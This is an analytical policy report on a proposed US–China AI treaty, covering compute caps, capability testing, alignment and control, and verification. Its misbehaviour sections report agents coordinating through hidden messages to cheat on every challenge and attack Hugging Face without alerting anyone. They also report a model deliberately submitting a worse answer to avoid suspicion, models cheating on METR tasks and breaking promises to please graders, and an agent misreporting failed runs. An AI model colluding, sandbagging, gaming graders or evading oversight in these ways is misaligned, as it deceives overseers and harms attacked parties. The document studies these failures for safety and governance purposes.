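This limit would also have to tighten over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. If a dangerous task needs 1,000 H100s for a day when the agreement is signed, then at the threefold rate it would need only about 110 H100s for a day two years later.

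#### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, though it is a small language model of an older kind.

Distillation does not by itself let developers surpass the best available teacher model. If everyone had always stayed under the same cap, distillation would mainly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities. But models trained with much more compute would already exist when a treaty began, and a developer under the cap could distill them. The usual way of counting compute makes this easy because it counts the compute used to train the student but not the teacher.

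Negotiators could close that gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total and by restricting access to the outputs of models above the cap. Neither rule would do much about models whose weights are already public, because anyone who has downloaded one can use it as a teacher without asking its developer.

#### Training across many small sites

Spreading a training run over many sites can hide it, though it doesn't make the model more capable for the same compute. A cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at the rate used earlier. Fifty such clusters could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, using 800 chips worth about $25 million at 2025 prices. This optimistically assumes that slow connections between the sites cause no loss. Barnett doesn't measure the loss, so the number of sites needed could be considerably higher.

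Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of model they could handle. If that failed, governments could lower the number of chips anyone may keep without monitoring, but they would then have to inspect many more owners. Internet providers could also look for the unusual data traffic of a distributed run, though a skilled violator might disguise it.

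### Would a cap slow the research too?

The estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when developers' compute was growing quickly. A cap would interrupt some of that growth. If finding better methods depends on growing compute, the cap wouldn't need to fall as fast as the table suggests.

Gundlach and colleagues have the strongest evidence that they do. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which takes more compute with either design. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

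The same invention became more valuable as developers scaled up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that earlier researchers who compared each year's models with an old design would have seen the newer design's lead widen, and could have mistaken that for a steady supply of new inventions.

The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together amount to only about a tenfold gain at 2023 levels of compute. Even if they all arrived in the six years after the Transformer appeared in 2017, the gain would be just under 1.5-fold a year. To offset gains at that rate, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall only to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ after two years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

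Epoch AI's main objection is that these experiments were tiny, using at most around 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about modern models rest on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also left out better training data and the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks data may explain much of the recent progress, since models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. A compute cap at GPT-3's level would have allowed that improvement.

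*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. Half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

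The catalogue understates how much compute research needs. It omits failed experiments, anything the leading American companies have kept secret, and often the later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a strict cap would then start to restrict research.

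Both sides can be right, because inventing a method can take much less compute than getting most of the benefit from it. The original Transformer experiments used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips, and most of the benefit came later, when companies built much larger models. A cap would cut off that later benefit but still let researchers invent comparable methods. Capability would then improve slowly most of the time, with an occasional large jump that a schedule of gradual cuts would not account for.

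How much research slows also depends on what the treaty caps. Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research compute and that experiments use the rest. A limit on the size of any one run would leave most of those experiments unaffected. Limiting all research compute would restrict them directly, but inspectors would have to track every small job in a data centre.

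No good measurement exists of how much a limit on compute would slow progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of research compute also halves the growth of time horizons, or cuts it by about 45 percent if the number of researchers keeps growing. This result follows largely from the model's assumption that experiments are the main bottleneck. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a weaker link, in which a developer with a quarter of the research compute still advances half as fast. Both assumptions could fail if AI systems come to do most of the research.

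A lasting cap might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers with fixed compute might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Those are the methods a secret project would most want. If a treaty pushed thousands of researchers towards such methods and let them publish the results, its cap could become harder to enforce.

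Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier on far less compute, which is the closest thing to a real-world test of a compute limit. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Chinese companies have been able to learn from a frontier that kept advancing, and a cap on both countries would remove much of that advantage. Their record is therefore a better guide to what a country could do by cheating while its rival kept advancing than to how fast both would improve under a cap they obeyed.

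## Tests of models: can a ceiling be written in terms of what AI can do?

A cap on ability, unlike a cap on training compute, would not have to keep falling as methods improve. Negotiators would need to agree on a dangerous ability to limit, a test for it and a maximum score. Suitable tests exist, and the US government already runs some on Chinese models. But they are least precise for the most capable models, and a ceiling would probably be set at that level.

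### Turning a test into a clause

Autonomous software work is a sensible ability to start with, because a system that can finish long programming projects alone can also do much of the work of AI research or a cyberattack. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this ability by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people do most of the tasks first, while METR times them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

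p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is its 50 percent time horizon (the t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose the two governments chose a ceiling of 40 hours, or one working week. The clause might forbid anyone from using, releasing or further training a model whose 50 percent horizon is above 40 hours, measured on at least 100 secret tasks with the best available tools.

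A 50 percent success rate is a reasonable standard for an office assistant but a lax one for an attacker, who can keep trying. If β is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon has a 10 percent chance of completing a 360-hour task, and a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, which lowers the second figure. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Still, a clause about cyberattacks should probably count the best of many attempts.

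The GPT-5 results also show why the clause needs so many tasks. Repeating a task adds little information if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails it. With five tasks, a model exactly at the limit would solve at least four by luck about one time in five. With 100 tasks, it would almost never solve 80. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or longer. If three people each spent 40 hours on each of 100 new tasks, the timing alone would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work, which two governments could easily afford.

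### How far a score can move

The choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A model measured at 40 hours might really be anywhere from 20 to 80, so negotiators have to decide which end of the range counts. Developers would have to stop at a measured 20 hours if a 40-hour ceiling applied to the top of the range, but could continue to a measured 80 if it applied to the bottom.

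Those two readings are two doublings apart. The post *METR Time Horizons* compares a recent doubling time of 3.5 months with an older one of seven, so two doublings take seven to 14 months. That is about as long as the American lead over China, or longer.

The uncertainty grows when a model can do nearly everything in the test. Understanding AI reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper bound. Fitting a different but reasonable curve to the results can also cut a recent model's 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent, which would reduce 40 hours to 26.

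The widest spread in estimates came from how cheating was scored. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A 40-hour ceiling would have allowed the model only if cheating counted as failure.

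Scores also depend on the effort assessors put in: the prompt they write, the tools they give the model and how much text they let it generate. CAISI notes that its scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons.

A test can understate what a model can do if it allows the model too little text. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An inspector could set the limit too low by accident, or a government could do so deliberately to help its own company's model pass. A treaty could guard against this by counting the highest score that either side's assessors obtain.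 Models can also behave differently when tested.

Comparing two models is easier than assigning one an exact number of hours. In a reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, someone from METR points out that the wide ranges come largely from the choice of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. The clause could therefore forbid any model that outperforms a named reference model on the same tasks. Both governments would need lasting access to the reference model, which is simple if its weights are public. They would also have to judge whether the reference model was safe.

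Tests also quickly become too easy for the best models. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

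This would be less of a problem for a fixed ceiling than it is for METR. METR has to keep up with the best models, but inspectors would need tasks only around the agreed limit, and a model that solved them all would clearly be over it. With a rising ceiling, like Plan A's, inspectors would need harder tasks each time the limit rose.

### Test scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared test scores with real work by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

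*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the newer models it covered met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of test scores. A ceiling written as a score on that index would have treated them as roughly equal.

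Models generally do better on well-defined tasks than on ones that need judgement, so a ceiling based on well-defined tests may take effect before a model can do the less defined work that negotiators fear. This problem is probably smaller for cyberattacks, where success is easy to define, than for AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. That is only one technique, but a clause about self-improving AI would be better based on whole research projects like this one than on programming tests.

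The gap is also closing. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a paying client's standard. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best result on the index has risen from 2.5 to 15.8 percent. Newer models and better supporting software both contributed, so better software could raise a model's score after inspectors had approved it.

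### Governments testing each other's models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models in 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and two versions of Z.ai's GLM. In its DeepSeek evaluation, V4 Pro's measured lag behind American models depended on who chose the tests. The lag was about two months on the tests that DeepSeek reported and eight months on CAISI's own tests, which CAISI had chosen before seeing any results.

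| Test | Material | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Held back | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Held back | 44% | 78% |

DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests. Those tests also leave less room for a stronger model to score higher, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to tuning.

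The United States and Britain ran the Kimi K3 evaluation jointly, through CAISI and UK AISI. Besides the simulated network attack, they gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. China couldn't do that without the companies' help, whereas anyone can download an open Chinese model and modify it. Equal inspection rights would therefore give Beijing a kind of access to American models that Washington already partly has to Chinese ones.

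A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department complains in Just Security that US testing of Chinese models has been slow and sporadic. By this account, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results languished inside the government. When CAISI published a DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Beijing would be unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral tester.

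*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's mandatory registration and testing of models, which began mainly as a way to control information online. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of more extreme risks in July 2025. It used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger, and found no model over a red line. The tested models are now old, but a treaty could use the same two-line design.

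### Testing before the ability exists

A test can find a dangerous ability only once some model has it. METR's process takes at least one to two weeks. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. If the model had been over a ceiling, the two governments would have had four days to stop its weights from becoming public. A treaty would also need a rule for handling any forbidden model found before its weights are public, such as requiring that the weights be deleted or sealed under joint guard.

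Forecasts can give some warning that models are approaching a ceiling. If the best model has a 10-hour horizon, it is two doublings from a 40-hour ceiling. That takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only seven if it doubles every 3.5. If a government planned on the slower rate and the faster one held, the best model would have a 160-hour horizon by month 14. Forecasts are therefore better for scheduling inspections than for replacing them.

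The other remedy is to test during training. The developer saves a copy of the model at agreed points, and assessors test it before training goes much further. Whitfill and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute went with a 2.8-fold increase in time horizon, or about 1.36-fold for each doubling. If assessors tested at every doubling, the developer would have to stop when the time horizon reached about 29 hours to be sure of staying under 40 hours at the next test. Allowing for a twofold measurement error lowers that stopping point to about 15 hours.

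Even this margin may be too small, because Whitfill and colleagues compared finished models, and reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability late in training. Assessors would need to test a saved copy of the model after each stage of training, ideally after giving it some extra training and good tools, to see what it could soon do. Embedded evaluators could do this more easily than visiting inspectors. Assessors would also need proof that the copy they tested came from the model in use.

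### Which methods rivals could share

Sheehan thinks methods of testing for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, but he warns that testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would judge each method by how much it improves safety compared with capability, so a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

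Rules for running tests and analysing the results pass easily, and many are already public. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on a public draft. ExecutiveGov reports that another NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its estimated accuracy on similar questions in general. A treaty should use the general estimate, because a developer can train a model to pass a fixed set.

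The tools and prompts that get the best performance from a model are much riskier to share, since they would make the rival's models more capable too. Each side could keep its own secret and disclose only the scores. Dangerous test questions should also stay secret, because they may contain harmful knowledge and because a developer who saw them could train on them. For some abilities, assessors can use a harmless test instead. PortBench, for example, measures skill at long programming jobs without requiring the model to carry out an attack.

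The two governments could still make their secret tests comparable. Each would write its own tasks to a shared specification, then run them on the same open-weight models and exchange the results. If one model scored 20 hours on the American tasks and 30 on the Chinese ones, and other models showed the same ratio, officials could convert between the two scales without seeing the other side's questions. This would also be a useful first joint exercise, because neither country would have to give the other access to its secret models.

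## Is alignment and control keeping up with capability?

Tests can show whether a model exceeds a ceiling, but negotiators still have to decide how high to set it. They could set it at the most capable system that developers can show to be safe, and raise it only as the evidence improves. Scher and Thiergart favoured a similar approach in 2024 but judged AI safety too immature to support it. Whether the field is still too immature depends on how fast capability is growing and how fast developers are getting better at showing that their systems are safe, which is known as assurance.

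A developer only has to show that a weak model couldn't do serious harm if it tried. Once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, the developer must show either that the safeguards around it would hold even if it worked against them (control) or that it wouldn't try to do harm (alignment). The best models are already so capable at cyberattacks that developers can't argue they are too weak to do serious harm, so the height of a ceiling now depends mostly on control and alignment.

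### How fast capability is growing

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, a skill that could speed up AI research. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. It decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and models were scored against the best human attempt on each problem. A model that matches that attempt's final result in half the computing time scores 2.

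Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A year of progress is therefore a 16-fold gain by the first measure and a 1.8-fold gain by the second. Models have become much faster at reaching expert-level results, but their ability to surpass those results has improved only gradually.

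They also had a model sort 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. When the scoring rule was hidden on four of the problems, as it usually is in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With so few problems, that drop could be chance.

The length of software task that models can complete is also growing quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor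 of 2.3. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at those needing judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is consistent with this. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a training program with the help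 of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

There is also evidence that benchmarks exaggerate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. The doubling times above are probably about right for tidy problems but too short for ordinary research work.

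### How models have misbehaved

#### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) summarises the two investigations, OpenAI's own and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, many on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, 22 percent of which had no proper solution. Since May, agents had been leaving each other messages in a store of software packages. During the July tests, 1,196 agents found the messages, and the agents linked this way took four hours to work out how to cheat on every challenge.

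Of those agents, 533 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 50 declined, and none alerted a human. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, puts the number nearer 700, so the count depends on what qualifies as taking part. The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for answers to the challenges, while METR's team thought most of them were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

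For safety assurance, OpenAI's response matters more than the agents' motives. The messages were on OpenAI's own systems, in something close to English. According to Leech and Fraser, OpenAI detected security problems or misalignment three times and either dismissed or failed to escalate them. A safety argument that relied on staff noticing and acting on such messages would have been wrong. METR's team had six days to investigate and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and the analyst in charge expects later incidents to be harder to understand.

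#### Other cases and cheating rates

Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model. A model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

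Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from published cases because they don't know how many runs the companies searched. A company that looked less hard or published less would appear safer. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a rate on TasteVal. After each run, an AI auditor read the transcripts for scores obtained in ways the task did not permit, and the researchers checked every flagged case by hand. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.0. Across all models, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking the results, which accounted for a third of invalid submissions.

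The result is encouraging because it shows that very capable models do not always cheat. But Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful prompts and tasks that left little room for cheating. Each model also made at most 48 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that cheats 5 percent of the time has about a 9 percent chance of completing 48 without cheating. Even that rate would matter in practice, because companies run thousands of agents. The setting may matter too, because Leech and Fraser think the July attack fits the theory that impossible tasks can trigger severe misbehaviour.

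#### Good behaviour for the grader

A model might also behave well in such tests only because it expects a grader, the program that scores its work, to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found a way to detect this, using two copies of a model trained on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model followed the leadership's wishes, the first copy would be more honest.

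The opposite happened with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning.

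OpenAI's released models get safety training, so they may be better than this. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders want in particular situations. For a treaty, a good score on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence when the model has learned to work out what testers reward.

### What developers can show today

Narrow safety claims are the easiest to support. For example, a developer might show that it can stop any of its agents within a minute of being ordered to. That claim would be useful because it is specific and an outsider could test it. But it would not assure anyone that someone would give the order, and the failure at OpenAI between May and July was in noticing and reacting.

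Control research generally lets a developer claim that a model of a certain ability, used in a certain setting, would be very unlikely to cause a particular harm undetected. The developer can make this claim without knowing the model's goals, but the claim no longer holds once models get better at evading the safeguards, or once many copies cooperate in a way the developer did not consider. A control-based safety case should therefore state the highest capability level it covers, and negotiators could use that level as the ceiling.

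Developers are much further from showing that a model is aligned. Ideally they would do this by examining its internal workings. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October that the internal structures of these systems may be more orderly than researchers believed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that some researchers were enthusiastic, but that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. If Hilton is even roughly right, developers cannot yet base a safety case on reading a model's aims from its weights.

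A rival government would also need to see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. That assessment covered research speed, but a safety case would raise the same difficulty. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They may see more than METR could publish, but Beijing would still have to trust an American evaluator's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

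### Two rates with no common unit

Capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can directly compare how fast they are growing. Researchers measure capability in hours of human work or multiples of an expert's efficiency. They measure safety in cheating rates, broken promises and incidents, and have rarely repeated the same safety test across several generations of models. The view that safety is falling behind is therefore a judgement, but it seems sound, given that capability has multiplied within a year and OpenAI failed for two months to deal with agents conspiring on its own machines.

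Time might provide a rough way to compare progress in alignment and control with progress in capability. Governments could record how long a developer takes, after first running a new model internally, to produce a safety case that outside assessors accept. If that takes longer than the interval between new models, assurance is falling behind.

The invented numbers below illustrate how different ceilings would affect the gap between capability and assurance, which is the highest level of capability that developers can show to be safe. The gap is capability divided by assurance, so developers have caught up when it reaches 1. Suppose capability doubles every six months and assurance every twelve, and capability is already four times assurance when the agreement is signed.

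| Rule | Gap at signing | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Growth in capability over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256-fold |
| Fixed halt | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | None |
| Speed limit, doubling every 12 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16-fold |
| Speed limit, doubling every 18 months | 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 6.3-fold |
| Evidence-gated ceiling | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4-fold |

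A speed limit narrows the gap only if it makes capability grow more slowly than assurance. At 12 months the gap stays the same, even though capability grows far more slowly than before. At 18 months the gap takes six years to close. Any speed limit, including a fixed wait between models, is therefore a guess if it is chosen without knowing how fast assurance is improving.

The halt and the evidence-gated ceiling have the same effect for two years, because the ceiling doesn't rise until assurance catches up. After that, the ceiling rises with assurance, while the halt still blocks systems that developers could show to be safe. The two-year figure also depends on assurance improving at the same pace while capability stands still. If assurance slowed to doubling every 24 months, catching up would take four years.

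### When to raise the ceiling and when to lower it

Since nobody can measure this gap, an evidence-gated treaty would need a list of conditions instead. Before the ceiling rose, the two governments might require that:

- assessors from both countries accept a safety case for the higher level, covering large numbers of agents working together;
- developers have operated at the present level for a set period without a serious incident they can't explain;
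- developers have caught, and acted on, misbehaviour that assessors staged without warning;
- the models' honesty survives a change in what they believe graders reward, as in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

The third condition addresses what went wrong at OpenAI, where alarms led to no action. The second is weaker than it looks, because a developer that sees no failures in n independent runs can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand clean runs would support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, and a company that ran a million tasks a day at that rate could have 1,000 failures daily. Agents that share a message board are not independent, so even this calculation is too optimistic.

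Governments should lower the ceiling if something happens that a safety case had ruled out, if important evidence turns out to be wrong, or if new software makes an approved model much more capable than it was when assessors examined it. Lowering it is awkward because the models above the new limit already exist. The two governments would restrict how those models are used, for example by cutting off their internet access, limiting the number of copies or barring them from AI research. Each would hesitate to impose such limits on its own companies unless the other did the same.

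A treaty could make the ceiling harder to raise than to lower. Both governments would have to agree to raise it, but either could lower it for, say, 60 days while assessors investigated an incident. The time limit would stop the leading country from using one accident to lock in its lead.

A shared ceiling would also depend on which country's safety evidence it was based on. Using the stronger evidence may let developers in the other country build systems they can't keep safe, while using the weaker evidence could let a government hold back both countries by neglecting safety research. Separate ceilings for each developer would reward good safety work, but they would let one country move ahead, and the country behind would suspect the assessors of bias.

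### Would extra time be well used?

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so he now wants the extra year or two.

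The reward-seeking study supports him. It appeared 15 months after OpenAI released o3, and researchers were still learning something important from saved copies of that model. Only OpenAI had the copies, so the study depended on the company's help. Extra time would be much less useful if companies kept such material to themselves.

One objection to a ceiling is that safety research needs stronger models. The worst failures may appear only in systems more capable than today's, and those systems might do the safety research far better than people can. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepts part of this. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he says that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could plausibly solve the problem in a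 few years. His group's plan therefore puts its long pause at the level of top human experts, not at today's level.

But those AI researchers would help only if they were honest, and developers can't yet show that they are. They might also not be developed soon enough. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI has improved fastest at work that a program can check automatically, which includes much of the research that makes models stronger. If the pattern continues, racing ahead would speed up capability research before it produced good safety researchers. The METR result can also support the objection, since a halt today would freeze models before they became useful for this kind of safety work.

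Kokotajlo argues that a few months would not be enough because a capable, misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on quickly finding and fixing each one. They may also have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, and safer methods may be slower. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if his plan goes ahead.

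It is also unclear how much time is available. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. But the 1.6-year shift is about as long as the delay Amodei wants, so one new measurement could reduce the estimated time available by about as much as a successful slowdown would add.

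The evidence supports some delay now, because researchers have useful work to do on existing models. It is much less clear that they would still be making good progress several years into a halt at today's level of capability.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Under a shared ceiling that rises only with evidence, each country would gain if the other's developers got better at assurance. Countries have helped rivals with safety before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that these devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

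AI safety research is often hard to separate from the technology it is meant to make safe. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint work on it. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, carries the first two risks because it makes models both safer and more useful. Tests of models' skill with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could expose national secrets.

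They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. For a ceiling, verification research is the easier of the two to justify, because neither government would trust an instrument that only the other understood.

Judged by the same four risks, tests for reward-seeking look fairly safe to share. Højmark and colleagues have already published their method, and it exposes a fault without making a model more capable, although a developer could misuse it by training a model until the test no longer detected the fault. Incident reports would also be valuable if companies removed details of their systems. For control, each side could disclose the claims in its safety cases and how its developers performed in staged incidents, without revealing how its safeguards work. Alignment training would be the hardest to share, because the methods that make a model reliable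 also make it a better product.

Researchers in the two countries already work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Universities could extend that work under existing export controls and partner checks. But a company owns some of the most useful material, including o3's saved copies and the full transcripts of the July attack, and academic exchange alone will not give researchers access to it.

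## Design studies: how verification tools would fit together

No government has built a system for checking another's AI development in detail, but researchers have designed several. The designs use much the same parts, such as inspectors, chip records and devices that monitor data centres. They differ mostly in their estimates of how long the parts would take to build, which depends heavily on how many secrets the inspected country wants to keep.

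### What a cheating state could do

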